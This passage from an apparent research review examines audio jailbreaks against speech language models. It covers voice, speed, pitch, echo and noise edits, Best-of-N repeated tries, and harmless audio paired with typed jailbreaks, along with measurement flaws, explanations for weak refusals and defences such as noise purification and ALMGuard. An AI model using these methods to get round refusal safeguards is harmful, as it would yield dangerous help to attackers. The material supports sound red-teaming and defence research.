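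Other systems may also process the sound differently before the language model receives it. Hughes and colleagues found signs that GPT-4o uses voice activity detection, which picks out the parts of a recording that contain speech. In their listening tests, GPT-4o detected that background noise or music had changed a clip but described the change incorrectly, while Gemini correctly reported background music every time. Both models received the same kinds of clip, so a single transcript can't represent what each model heard.

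Recording length can cause a similar mismatch. DiVA uses Whisper's encoder, which accepts at most 30 seconds of sound, and Hughes and colleagues suspect this limit kept some of their longer attacks from working. A 16-second request played at half speed would be too long. Transcription software usually processes long recordings in pieces, so it could produce a perfect transcript of a request whose ending never reached DiVA.

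Using Whisper as a filter can also bias the test, because a model that shares Whisper's encoder will probably handle the remaining recordings well, while a model with a different encoder may not. A better check is to ask the tested model to transcribe the recordings, although it may refuse to repeat a harmful request, or may process speech more accurately when transcribing than in conversation.

### Meaning scores and human listeners

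Song and colleagues tried to measure meaning more directly. They used GPTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are, to compare Whisper's transcripts of the original and edited recordings, and set a minimum score for an acceptable edit.

To choose that minimum, they applied up to 15 rounds of random edits to recordings and took 10 clips from each round. Three students rated how easy the clips were to understand, from 0 to 10. After 13 rounds, most clips scored below 4, the level at which some parts may be impossible to understand. The team then applied 13 rounds of edits to the whole dataset and used the average similarity between the transcripts, 0.638, as the minimum.

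This threshold is too low. It is the average score at a level of distortion where listeners struggled with most clips, so recordings that are hard to understand would often score above it and pass. It also depends on very few ratings, since each round had only 10 clips.

Song and colleagues added two further protections by stopping the actual search at 10 rounds and having people check that all the edited recordings were intelligible. The human check is probably the stronger of the two, but the paper doesn't report how many recordings failed it or whether the listeners already knew the words. Knowing them beforehand makes distorted speech much easier to understand.

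Hughes and colleagues also relied on listening. For their tests of single edits, they chose the most extreme settings at which a person could still mostly understand the speech. This is a reasonable way to choose a range, but it doesn't measure how much of each recording the models recognized correctly.

### How judges handle misheard requests

The judge's instructions determine whether a harmful answer to the wrong question counts as a successful jailbreak. In the ten-model comparison, the judge received the original request and had to decide whether the answer complied with it, so an answer to a different request shouldn't count. Cheng and colleagues required only that the answer be long enough and that Llama Guard 3 classify it as harmful, so the same answer could count as a success.

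Looking for refusal phrases is less reliable because "Sorry, I can't make that out" may count as a refusal, while a friendly answer about something else counts as a successful attack. Mishearing is one possible reason the edits Song and colleagues selected led to fewer refusal phrases but also less relevant answers.

A minimum answer length removes replies such as "Could you repeat that?" but keeps long answers that are off topic. Some models, for example, reacted to heavily altered requests by trying to decode a hidden message. Hughes and colleagues therefore excluded answers with phrases suggesting this, as well as short answers and restated requests.

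Human review catches some of the remaining mistakes, but only if the reviewers read answers where mishearing is likely. Cheng and colleagues report that their volunteers agreed with every success Llama Guard 3 found, but those answers all came from unedited recordings, where mishearing should be least common. In the ten-model comparison, the reviewers read answers to edited recordings. They worked from pairs of requests and answers, as the judge did, so their close agreement with the judge shows that both applied the same rules but doesn't show what the models heard.

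In that comparison, the judge must rarely have flagged answers wrongly on three of the models. Each model received 20 versions of 100 requests, so if the judge had wrongly flagged just 1% of the answers, about 18 requests per model would have appeared to succeed by mistake. Only 1 request succeeded on Qwen3-Omni, and only 3 each on DeSTA2.5-Audio and Fun-Audio-Chat. False alarms could still be more common on a model that hears less well or refuses less often.

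### Harmless control questions

Harmless questions with the same audio edits would show how much a model still understands. If it answers 95% of plain questions correctly and 63% of edited ones, the edit has removed about a third of its correct answers. The model has no safety reason to refuse these questions, so most of the loss must come from mishearing them.

None of the main tests of signal edits includes this control. The ten-model comparison sent its 100 harmless requests only as plain recordings. Sending edited versions too would have helped, but only partly, because the comparison counts refusals and doesn't check whether answers are correct. It counts a model's statement that it is unable to help as a refusal, but not a reasonable clarifying question. Two models with equal trouble hearing could therefore get very different refusal rates on harmless requests.

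Questions with short, checkable answers would avoid this problem. "How many days are there in March?" has one right answer, and a wrong one usually shows that the model misheard the question. The questions should also include some longer, less common words, because a model may recognise everyday phrases in noise that would hide a technical term.

### How loud was the noise?

Readers could judge the risk of mishearing for themselves if papers reported the strength of their edits clearly. For background noise, they often don't.

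| Source | Reported noise level | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Signal-to-noise ratio of −30 dB | The noise would have 1,000 times the power of the speech |
| Hughes and colleagues, list of edits | Inaudible at −10 dB, dominant at 30 dB | The sign is reversed |
| Hughes and colleagues, tests of single edits | Nearly covers the request at −25 dB, almost absent at 25 dB | The sign is right, but they put equal loudness at 1 and not at 0 dB |
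| Song and colleagues | No level for rain, crying, horns or music | Readers can't tell how clear the speech was |
| *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* | White noise with an amplitude of 0.003 or 0.006 | The ratio depends on how loud the speech was |

The −30 dB figure from Cheng and colleagues matters most, because machine noise produced the largest rise in their results. If the sign is reversed, as seems likely, a barely audible hum nearly doubled the attack success rate on SALMONN-13B. The figure may instead describe the noise relative to the loudest sound the file can hold, in which case the true ratio of speech to noise would differ for each recording. The recordings are public, so measuring a few could settle this.

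The context shows that Hughes and colleagues use the usual sign, where a positive number of decibels means the background sound is quieter than the recording. Their Best-of-N attack adds three background sounds and draws the level of each from a bell curve centred on 10 dB, with about two-thirds of draws between 5 and 15 dB. A typical sound therefore has a tenth of the recording's power. If the sign were reversed, it would have ten times the recording's power, and the request would be almost impossible to hear, which doesn't fit success rates of 59% to 87%.

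A noise amplitude such as 0.006 is harder to interpret. If the speech has an average amplitude of 0.1 and the noise averages 0.006, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 24 dB, which is fairly clean. But the same attack can also turn the speech down by 12 dB, and if it does so before adding the noise, the ratio falls to about 12 dB even though the reported noise level is the same.

### A minimal test

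A study could separate the four outcomes without much extra equipment or cost:

1. Match each harmful request with a harmless question of similar length and vocabulary that has a short, checkable answer.
2. Record both sets in the same voice, in a plain and an edited version. Measure the signal-to-noise ratio from the speech and noise tracks before mixing them, and publish the formula.
3. Send every recording to the model. If the attack allows 20 tries, give the plain recording 20 tries as well.
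4. In a separate conversation, ask the same model to transcribe each recording. If it refuses to transcribe harmful requests, use its results on the harmless questions to estimate how often it understands the edited speech.
5. Ask reviewers who don't know which version they are reading to sort the answers into the four outcomes. They should read every flagged answer and a random sample of the others.
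6. Report all four counts for each version, and compare compliance on the requests that the model understood both times.
7. When a flagged answer follows a faulty transcript, type both the original request and the transcript into the model. If it refuses the original but answers the transcript, the changed words are enough to explain the answer.

A hundred requests would be enough to detect a large effect, but not one as small as the rise from 10% to 15% in the example. If the two versions used different requests, a study would need about 700 requests that the model understood in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Using the same requests in both versions usually reduces this number.

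## Why does refusal training fail to cover changes in the voice?

The best-supported explanation is that a model that refuses a request often still has a small chance of answering it, and changing the voice gives the attacker another try. Changing the spelling of a text prompt or altering a picture does the same. Gaps in refusal training can increase the chance of an answer, as can the tuning that teaches a language model to handle speech. There is less evidence that models store the sound of a request in a way that weakens refusals.

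The four main explanations make different predictions, although more than one can be true.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| **Training gap.** The model learned to refuse typed or clean spoken requests, but its ability to understand speech extends further. | Altered speech succeeds more often than plain speech, and refusal training on altered speech closes the gap. |
| **Erosion.** Tuning a language model on speech weakens refusals it already had. | Refusals get weaker for plain recordings too. |
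| **Separate sound.** The model keeps a record of how a request sounds, and this affects whether it refuses. | Models that keep this record longest are the most sensitive to edits. |
| **More chances.** Any variation gives a partly random process more opportunities to fail. | The same thing happens with text and images. |

### Did models learn to refuse only in text?

The training-gap explanation goes back to *Jailbroken* by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023). They argued that a model's general training covers many more kinds of input than its refusal training, so it may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. Altered speech could be one of those forms.

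Refusal training mostly does cover plain speech. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) sent the 100 JailbreakBench requests to five recent models, both as text and as synthetic speech. The average harmfulness of the answers, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.04 for typed requests and 0.05 for spoken ones. The share of answers without a refusal phrase rose more, from 10% to 26%, but few of the extra answers can have contained much harmful detail.

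Tests on three generations of Qwen models suggest the same. The figures are the share of answers that were harmful before any extra safety training. They come from *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), by the same group as *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*.

| Model | Typed question | Spoken question | Spoken question with a typed instruction |
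|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.5% | not supported | 56.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9% | 6.2% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 13.1% | 8.6% | 10.0% |

In both models that accept speech alone, spoken questions succeeded less often than typed ones. Refusal training in these models must therefore cover at least some speech, though it could still fail to cover altered speech.

Chen and colleagues also tried the kinds of edits that Cheng and colleagues developed, and the average harmfulness score rose to 0.23. The rise suggests a gap between plain and altered speech, though some of it may come from repetition, because Cheng and colleagues' strongest attack allows 32 tries per request. Qwen3-Omni's score rose from 0.04 to 0.32, which is hard to reconcile with the ten-model comparison, where 20 signal edits succeeded against it on only 1 of the same 100 requests. The two tests used different edits and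 judges, and some of Cheng and colleagues' edits change the speaker's voice or emotion.

Training experiments give more direct evidence that models can fail to refuse because of gaps in their training. In the reshaping study, Yang and colleagues used 700 harmful spoken questions and a harmless version of each, which GPT-4-Turbo made by changing one to three words. They trained only the language model and left the speech encoder unchanged.

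Their method uses the fact that refusals by these models usually begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry". Just before its first word, the model has an internal vector v, and the score for "I" is

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where the weights w are fixed. The team measured how v differs, on average, between harmful questions that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. They kept the parts of this difference that raise the score for "I" most. They then trained the model to shift its vectors for harmful questions in that direction and its vectors for harmless questions the opposite way.

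This cut Qwen-Audio's rate of harmful answers from 56.7% to 7.5%. Before training, a plot of the model's vectors showed harmful and harmless questions mixed together. After ten passes through the data, they formed two groups. Since the encoder hadn't changed, it must already have been passing on enough information to tell the two apart, but the language model hadn't learned to use that information to refuse.

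Training only on spoken questions also lowered the rate for typed questions, from 19.5% to 0.5%. But the training and test recordings were both plain synthetic speech, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would still refuse if the voice had an echo or a different pitch.

### Does learning to process speech weaken refusals?

A developer who adds speech to a language model usually tunes it on spoken questions and answers. If this weakens refusals, the finished model will be less safe than the text model it started from. This can happen even when the training data is harmless.

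In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), who also ran the accent experiments, tested how further tuning affects three finished speech models. They tuned each model on harmless spoken questions with the encoder frozen, then played it the 520 AdvBench requests in plain synthetic speech. In some versions they tuned only on the quarter of the questions closest to harmful requests in meaning or in sound.

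| Model | Before tuning | Random quarter | Closest in meaning | Closest in sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 87.1% | 34.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 9.4% | 23.5% |

Training on harmless clips clearly can damage refusals, but the amount of damage varies erratically. When the training uses half of the questions instead of a quarter, Kimi-Audio's figure falls from 87.1% to 27.5%. The "closest in sound" column is also hard to interpret. One synthesizer read all the harmful requests, so some training clips may have counted as close just because they resembled its voice.

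Speech itself isn't always the cause. Audio Flamingo 3's attack success rate fell to 2.1% after tuning on written transcripts of the questions closest in meaning, compared with 20.2% after tuning on the recordings. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was higher after tuning on text (16.4%) than after tuning on speech (9.4%).

Roh and colleagues calculated a "refusal direction" for each layer of the language model by subtracting the average internal state for answered requests from the average for refused ones. After the models were tuned on speech, their states in layers 20 to 26 of 28 had a much smaller component along this direction. The researchers conclude that the models still detect harmful requests but no longer refuse them. For Audio Flamingo 3, they calculated the direction from 480 refused requests and 40 answered ones, which is a reasonable basis. For Qwen2.5-Omni, they had 519 refusals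 and only one answer, so the direction may largely reflect the topic of that one request.

Ordinary safety training can backfire in a similar way. In the reshaping study, Yang and colleagues first gave Qwen2-Audio standard tuning on 1,400 spoken questions with safe answers, including refusals of harmful questions. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 10.9% to 36.1% for typed questions and from 6.2% to 19.8% for spoken ones.

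These experiments tune models that can already process speech, so they don't directly test the erosion explanation. A direct test would compare a text model with the speech model its developers built by attaching an encoder to it. Erosion alone also can't explain why an edited recording succeeds where a plain one fails, because both go to the same weakened model. But it can explain why the model's starting point matters. In the ten-model comparison, signal edits worked mostly on models that already complied with some plain requests, and erosion is one way a model can come to do so.

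### Do models keep the sound apart from the meaning?

A language model processes its input in a sequence of layers, each of which updates the internal states from the layer before. Cheng and colleagues examined these states in three models as the models processed edited recordings of the same questions. They plotted the states with t-SNE, a method for showing complex data in two dimensions that is designed to keep similar items close together.

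In all three models, the encoder's output formed groups according to the edit. Sped-up recordings lay near other sped-up recordings, whatever the question. The models differed in what happened next:

- **Qwen2-Audio** regrouped the recordings by meaning by layer 8. By layer 31, edited recordings lay close to the originals.
- **MiniCPM-o-2.6** began regrouping earlier but didn't finish, and its recordings were still somewhat scattered at layer 27.
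- **SALMONN-7B** still had separate groups for different edits at layer 31.

This order matches the models' sensitivity to single edits, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that SALMONN's separate groups explain its vulnerability. Three models are too few to support that conclusion, and the text model inside SALMONN had little refusal training, which could also explain the vulnerability. The t-SNE plots can also distort the distances between groups.

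Even if the pattern is real, it explains why a model is sensitive to audio edits better than it explains why those edits jailbreak it. Some single edits raised SALMONN-7B's attack success rate by more than 20 points and others lowered it by as much, so edits can make a model that keeps the sound either easier or harder to jailbreak. A model that regroups inputs by meaning is still vulnerable to repeated attempts, since Qwen2-Audio complied with nearly half of the requests within 32 combinations of edits.

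In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made more precise measurements on two other models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. They trained a simple classifier on each layer to identify the speaker's age, sex or emotion. These classifiers did well on layers 0 to 6, but their accuracy dropped at layer 7 and eventually fell almost to chance. Classifiers for the meaning of a spoken command improved sharply at layer 7 and got worse after layer 14.

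This suggests that the models discard much of the information about the speaker's voice as they extract the meaning. That is consistent with Feng and colleagues' test, in which Qwen2.5-Omni complied with almost no requests spoken in emotional voices.

But some information about the voice survives. The team also trained the models to adapt their answers to the speaker, for instance by telling a child to ask an adult for help. Each test question came in two contrasting voices. An answer scored 1 if it suited the speaker, 0 if it was general and −1 if it suited the other kind of speaker, so a model that ignored the voice would average about 0. When the team trained only layers 20 to 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni, it scored 0.575 on age, which was possible only if information about the speaker still reached those layers. Kimi-Audio scored −0.04 after the same training, so less of this information may survive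 there, at least in a form that late layers can use.

Even if a classifier finds little trace of the voice, the voice may still affect whether the model refuses. The study didn't test jailbreaks. A model that responds to a child's voice can be more careful with a child, but it may also answer a harmful request differently when the voice changes.

### How similar are spoken and typed requests inside the model?

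If a spoken request and its typed version produced identical internal states, the model would have to treat them alike. Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a formal limit. They measured the difference between the two sets of states with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The limit is

| harmful rate when spoken − harmful rate when typed | ≤ √( KL / 2 )

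They estimated the divergence at the last layer for three jailbreaks that reword typed requests. The table shows four of the six results and gives average harmfulness scores instead of rates.

| Model and jailbreak | KL | Largest possible gap | Typed score | Spoken score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
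| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM | 3.33 | no limit | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| InteractiveOmni, PAP | 3.40 | no limit | 0.83 | 0.35 |

The measured gap between the spoken and typed versions of an attack is larger when the attack depends on features that speech can't reproduce. ReNeLLM, for example, depends on written formatting, much of which is lost when the prompt is spoken.

The paper calls this similarity a curse because jailbreaks that work in text also work in speech. But the same limit applies to refusals. As Chen and colleagues mention, the estimated divergence could also be small for plain harmful requests, which the models usually refused in both text and speech.

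The researchers also changed the tone of voice, the speaking speed and the synthesizer, using PAP requests on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The KL divergence could still fall below 2 in the middle and late layers. This is compatible with the model treating all the voices alike but doesn't show that it does, because a KL of 2 allows a gap of up to 1, which rules out nothing, and even a KL of 1.5 allows a gap of up to 0.87. The researchers didn't test noise, echo or reverberation, which could move the internal states further from those for text.

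### Harmless audio beside a typed jailbreak

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic Interference*, come closest to a causal test of whether sound can weaken refusals. In their attack, the harmful request is typed and the audio contains only a harmless sentence, such as a request for immediate help, so the model can't mishear the harmful request.

They first generated 5,000 recordings of a neutral sentence in random voices and chose a varied subset. They then had the harmless sentences read in the chosen voices and ranked these recordings by how much they helped typed jailbreaks succeed. The attack starts with the typed jailbreak alone. If that fails, it adds up to 30 of the top-ranked recordings, one at a time. The table shows how much the choice of voice mattered.

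| Model | Typed jailbreak alone | With an ordinary synthetic voice | With the 30 lowest-ranked voices | With the 30 highest-ranked voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 51.0% | 85.2% | 98.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 56.1% | 71.1% | 67.5% | 75.6% |

Most of the increase appeared even with an ordinary synthetic voice. On GPT-4o-Audio, that voice did slightly better than the 30 lowest-ranked voices, and with only about 40 graded requests, the differences between the three kinds of voice could be due to chance. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the unusual voices seemed to help, but their ranking made almost no difference.

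The extra tries may account for much of the rest of the gain. The attack keeps every success from the typed jailbreak and adds up to 30 more tries, so its success rate can't be lower than the typed jailbreak's. Giving the typed jailbreak the same number of extra tries would show how much of the gain comes from the sound.

Wang and colleagues also looked at the model's first word. They defined a refusal margin as

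margin = highest score for a word that starts a refusal − highest score for a word that starts a compliant answer

Adding the harmless audio lowered this margin. Copying internal states from a run with audio into a run without it made the margin collapse, and copying in the other direction restored it. This confirms that the changed internal states produce the changed first word, which is almost guaranteed because the model calculates each word from those states. It doesn't show which part of the audio is responsible. Copying only the part of the state that encodes the voice, with a different ordinary voice as a comparison, would test that.

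### The same weakness in text and images

Random changes to typed requests work about as well as altered voices, which is evidence that altered voices don't succeed because of a flaw in how models process speech. After 10,000 tries with random typos and capital letters, Hughes and colleagues got harmful answers to 78% of requests from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 94% from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DiVA, the speech model based on Llama 3 8B, reached 87% with spoken requests. The text model was vulnerable without a speech encoder, so the attack can work even when refusal training hasn't been weakened by adding one.

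Varied images of the request also worked, on up to 88% of requests to Claude 3 Opus. Every model that accepted both typed requests and images resisted the images better. Some models were more vulnerable to speech than to text, and others were more vulnerable to text.

These attacks succeed more often than repeating the same request would. Within 500 tries, random changes to typed requests succeeded 22 times as often as repeating the original on GPT-4o, and 3.5 times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For spoken requests, changes succeeded three to five times as often. These ratios are not evidence that changing the sound is especially effective.

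Pictures gave the most extreme result. Repeating a plain picture never worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but varied pictures sometimes did. The paper reports their success rate within 500 tries as 56%, which must be a mistake, because the rate for the full 7,200 tries is 33%.

Inputs that had succeeded once worked again only 30% of the time for text, 25% for pictures and 15% for speech when the team resent them. We would expect this if many of these requests sit close to the boundary between refusal and compliance.

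*Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) shows how easily the effect of extra tries can be mistaken for a special weakness. The study tested 16 text models at temperature 0 on typed requests reworded in 11 styles, such as fearful, polite or threatening. On the HarmBench requests, the average success rate across models was 10.4% for the original wording and 36.1% for the versions that GPT-4.1 rewrote.

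The second figure appears to count a request as successful if any of the 11 styles worked. If so, most of the apparent effect of style comes from having 11 tries. Individual styles had average success rates between 2.3% and 13.8%, and only three (curious, fearful and compassionate) did better than the original wording, so those three may have a small effect of their own. The comparison with voices is loose because the rewriting changes the words, but a test that combines results from many emotional voices could overstate their effect in the same way.

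### How the explanations can combine

The refusal margin provides a way to combine the four explanations. Suppose the margins for different versions of a request follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model complies when the margin falls below zero, so how often it complies depends on how many standard deviations μ is above zero.

| Average margin | Chance per try | Within 20 tries | Within 600 tries |
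|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.13% | 2.7% | 56% |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 1σ | 16% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A training gap or erosion lowers μ. If information about the sound survives into the late layers, σ increases, because the same words then produce a wider range of margins. More tries give the attacker more draws from the curve. All of these raise the attack success rate, so the rate alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

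This model is a simplification, since real tries on one request aren't independent and an answer can begin agreeably and still end in a refusal. But it fits two of the clearest findings about signal edits. Twenty tries have little effect on a model with a large margin but a large effect on one with a small margin, as in the ten-model comparison. Hundreds of tries can jailbreak even models that looked safe, as they did in JALMBench.

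Random variation is the best-supported explanation, but it is incomplete. It explains how a small chance of a successful jailbreak grows with the number of tries, but not why that chance is larger for one model than another. The training experiments address that difference better. Extra tries also can't explain the large effect of a single edit, such as echo in Kumar and colleagues' test of weapons-related questions, if each recording was sent only once. If that result holds up, a specific sensitivity to sound or a gap in refusal training would be a more plausible explanation.

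### An experiment that could decide

One experiment could separate these explanations by training four copies of the same open speech model for the same number of steps:

- **Copy A** learns from harmless questions in plain speech.
- **Copy B** learns from typed harmful requests with refusals, mixed with typed harmless questions and answers.
- **Copy C** learns from the same material as copy B, in plain speech.
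- **Copy D** learns from the same material in speech with changes of speed and pitch, but never with noise or echo.

The researchers would then test the original model and all four copies on new requests. They would try each request 20 times in each of four forms: a plain recording, a recording with changes of speed and pitch, a recording with noise and echo, and text with random typos. For the edited recordings, they would count only requests that the model could transcribe correctly.

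Researchers would also need a causal version of the layer plots. At a middle layer, they could train a classifier to recognise the audio edit, remove the information it relies on from the model's internal state, and let the model continue. As a control, they could remove an equal amount of unrelated information.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Training gap | Copy D resists changes of speed and pitch much better than copy C, but is little better with typos. |
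| Erosion | Copy A complies more often than the original model, even with plain recordings. |
| Separate sound | Removing information about the edit brings compliance back to the plain rate, and the control doesn't. |
| More chances | Typos help about as much as audio edits that shift the refusal margin by a similar amount, and any training that raises the average margin protects against both. |

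If copy D also resisted noise and echo better than copy C, it would have learned something more general than how to refuse fast or high-pitched speech. With 100 requests, the whole test would need about 40,000 answers, fewer than the 49,940 edited recordings that Cheng and colleagues made for their explicit questions alone.

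## Can cleaning up the sound before the model hears it stop these attacks?

Cleaning up the sound can undo some signal edits, but it probably won't stop an attacker who can keep trying. It does nothing about an accent or an angry voice. Most of the strong published results concern a different attack, in which the attacker fits noise to one model.

Normalization brings incoming speech to a standard speed, pitch, loudness and noise level. Purification is a broader term for any processing that removes or disrupts what an attacker added.

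Even a perfect cleaner would only make a model treat an edited recording like a plain one. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, this would have cut the average attack success rate with 20 signal edits from 22% to about 7%, the rate for plain requests. The 46% rate for changed voices would have stayed the same. Cleaning could even make a model less safe by removing an edit that makes it safer. Machine noise lowered Qwen2-Audio's rate by 6.1 points in Cheng and colleagues' test, so removing the noise should raise it again.

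### What each step can undo

Loudness levelling multiplies the whole recording by a constant so that its average level meets a target. This reverses a uniform volume change, unless the louder version exceeded the file format's limit, but that edit had no clear effect in the tests by Hughes and colleagues. Levelling works poorly when only the start is loud. If the first second of a four-second request is amplified tenfold, the average power rises about 26-fold, and levelling divides the whole waveform by about 5. The first second is then still at about twice its proper level, and the rest is at about a fifth. A compressor, which adjusts the level from moment to moment, would do better but would also flatten the stress that speakers put on important words.

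Resampling audio at half the usual rate of 16,000 measurements per second lowers the highest frequency it can contain from 8,000 to 4,000 Hz, roughly the limit of a traditional phone line. This removes half the power of white noise, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 3 dB at most, but it also removes much of the difference between "s" and "f". Crowd noise occupies the same frequencies as speech, so a filter can't separate them. In *SceneGuard* (2025), which adds background noise to recordings to hinder voice cloning, low-pass filtering and downsampling damaged the speech more than the protective noise.

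Spectral gating is a common way to remove noise from a recording. It estimates the usual noise energy in each frequency band, then turns down every part of the spectrogram that isn't clearly above that level. This works well on a steady hum or hiss, but crowd noise changes constantly and contains other voices, which a gate can easily let through as if they were the speaker's.

A simple echo is easy to remove if its strength α and delay d are known:

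x(t) = x'(t) − α·x(t − d)

The software works forward from the start of the recording, subtracting the echo of the sound it has already recovered. In practice it has to estimate both values, and a real room has thousands of reflections. Common methods predict the late reflections from earlier sound and subtract the prediction, which leaves some reverberation behind. Removing reverberation is worth testing properly because reverberation had the largest effect of any edit in the accent experiment by Roh and colleagues. But many of those recordings were badly distorted, and cleaning can't reliably restore lost words.

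Tempo correction measures the speaking rate and stretches or compresses the recording to a standard pace. But some people naturally talk fast, and correcting their recordings adds small distortions without undoing any tampering.

Pitch correction requires guessing the speaker's normal pitch. A voice at 200 Hz may be a woman speaking normally, or a man at 126 Hz whose recording someone has raised by eight semitones. The resonances of the throat and mouth can help tell these apart, because a basic pitch shift moves them too, but they also differ between adults and children. The rising-pitch edit is even harder to correct, because flattening it would also flatten the rise that marks a question in English, and in Mandarin it could change the words.

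Voice activity detection keeps only the parts of a recording that contain speech, so it can remove added silence, one of the random edits in the ten-model comparison. It would probably also discard the silent files that changed Qwen models' answers to typed questions. It can't remove noise that overlaps the words, and it may remove whispered speech.

None of these steps removes an accent, because an accent is part of every vowel and there is no original recording underneath it. The same is true of panic, anger or a real whisper. Qian and Li levelled the loudness of all their recordings and resampled them to the same rate before testing, and their altered voices still succeeded far more often than the neutral one. (They didn't test unlevelled versions, so the levelling may have helped a little.)

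A more drastic option is to transcribe the request and have a synthesizer read the transcript in a standard voice. That would remove accent, emotion and signal edits all at once. But it would also turn an end-to-end model into something close to a cascaded system, and the model would receive every transcription error.

### Adding noise to disrupt noise

*SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple purifier that adds white noise to all audio the model receives. This works against fitted noise because the fit depends on exact values in the waveform. The white noise disturbs those values, but the speech encoder can usually ignore it.

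The Amazon team built four speech models and used full access to their parameters to fit a faint noise to each harmful request. These attacks succeeded 90% to 94% of the time. Adding white noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 60 dB cut the success rate to between 3% and 8%. At that ratio, the white noise has a millionth of the power of the speech, far too little for a listener to notice. Louder white noise, at 24 dB, cut the success rate to 2.5% or less.

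This is an impressive result against fitted noise, but it is weak evidence about crowd noise or a change of speed, which don't depend on exact values in the same way. As a control, Peri and colleagues also sent requests with ordinary white noise and counted a success if any of three tries worked. Among requests that each model had at first handled safely, this succeeded on 0.3% to 7.3% for their own models, and on 20% at 30 dB and 22% at 60 dB for SpeechGPT. Since almost inaudible noise did as well as louder noise, the extra tries probably explain most of those successes. The defence adds the same kind of noise, so it can't be expected to prevent them.

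Other cleaning methods give mixed results against fitted noise. Sadasivan and colleagues tried to block the noise that made Qwen2-Audio produce a wake phrase. The original file still worked in 70% of runs after spectral gating at full strength, and gating at three-quarters strength or less had no effect. EnCodec, a neural codec that compresses sound and rebuilds it, blocked the attack completely at rates up to 12 kilobits per second, but the attack worked in half the runs at 24 kilobits per second.

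A codec is designed to preserve what a listener would notice. It can remove fitted noise, but a good codec should keep a higher voice or an echo because a listener would notice both.

Ordinary compression did much worse as a defense in *AudioJailbreak* (2025), which is a different paper from Song and colleagues' similarly named benchmark. The attacker that the paper calls weak still succeeded more than 90% of the time after MP3 or AAC compression. One suggested reason is that some of the recordings jailbroke the model before anyone had optimized them, so they didn't depend on optimized details that compression could disrupt.

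### Adding a sound that encourages refusal

*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed pattern to the spectrogram of every request instead of cleaning the sound. The pattern is chosen to push the model towards refusing harmful requests.

To find the pattern, the team took 50 harmful recordings and applied three attacks to them. They then adjusted the pattern step by step to make a standard refusal more likely. To protect ordinary speech, they restricted it to certain frequency bands, scoring each band by

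score = effect on refusal / effect on speech recognition

and kept the 48 highest-scoring bands of 128. This restriction matters a great deal. With the pattern in all 128 bands, Qwen2-Audio's word error rate rose from 6.9% to 26.9%, compared with 8.7% in the restricted version.

The table gives average attack success rates on four models. The first three attacks use optimized sound, including one from *I am bad* (2025). The last two, PAIR and PAP, only reword the request, which a speech synthesizer then reads aloud.

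| Defence | AdvWave | AdvWave-P | *I am bad* | PAIR | PAP | Word error rate, Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 68.5% | 29.3% | 39.1% | 41.2% | 6.9% |
| Added noise | 15.0% | 22.4% | 15.4% | 35.5% | 42.9% | 12.1% |
| Smoothing | 18.4% | 36.9% | 20.5% | 34.1% | 42.8% | 8.7% |
| Downsampling | 21.5% | 41.3% | 11.1% | 35.9% | 42.6% | 7.9% |
| ALMGuard | 4.6% | 7.8% | 1.9% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 8.7% |

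On average, the three simple cleaners more than halved AdvWave's success rate but barely affected PAIR and PAP, where the sound was already clean. The results also varied widely between models. Added noise cut AdvWave's success rate from 86.4% to 3.7% on Qwen2-Audio, but only from 78.1% to 54.8% on LLaMA-Omni.

ALMGuard did better on all five attacks. The 4.6% in the paper's abstract is the result for AdvWave, while the average over all six attacks tested fell from 41.6% to 14.6%. None of the six is a plain change of speed, pitch or background noise. ALMGuard might still help against such changes, because it adds its pattern after the attacker has finished editing and doesn't need to identify the edit.

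Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that the protection extends to new attacks. With n training examples and 95% confidence, the average loss on new examples exceeds the average on the training examples by at most

√( ln 40 / (2n) )

on a scale from 0 to 1. If 50 recordings under three attacks count as 150 examples, the margin is 0.11. But the proof treats the pattern as fixed in advance, whereas the team tuned it on those same examples. It also assumes that future attacks come from the same mix as the training attacks. A pitch-shifted request doesn't, so the bound gives no assurance about it.

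### A small test with altered voices

Qian and Li also tried adding noise to defend Qwen2-Audio against their altered voices. They adapted their second defence from *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which sends the model the original input and several noisy copies, sorts the answers into two groups by similarity, and returns a typical answer from the larger group. The ten-model comparison lists *SmoothGuard* among defences for audio. Su and colleagues describe an audio version, but all their experiments use images.

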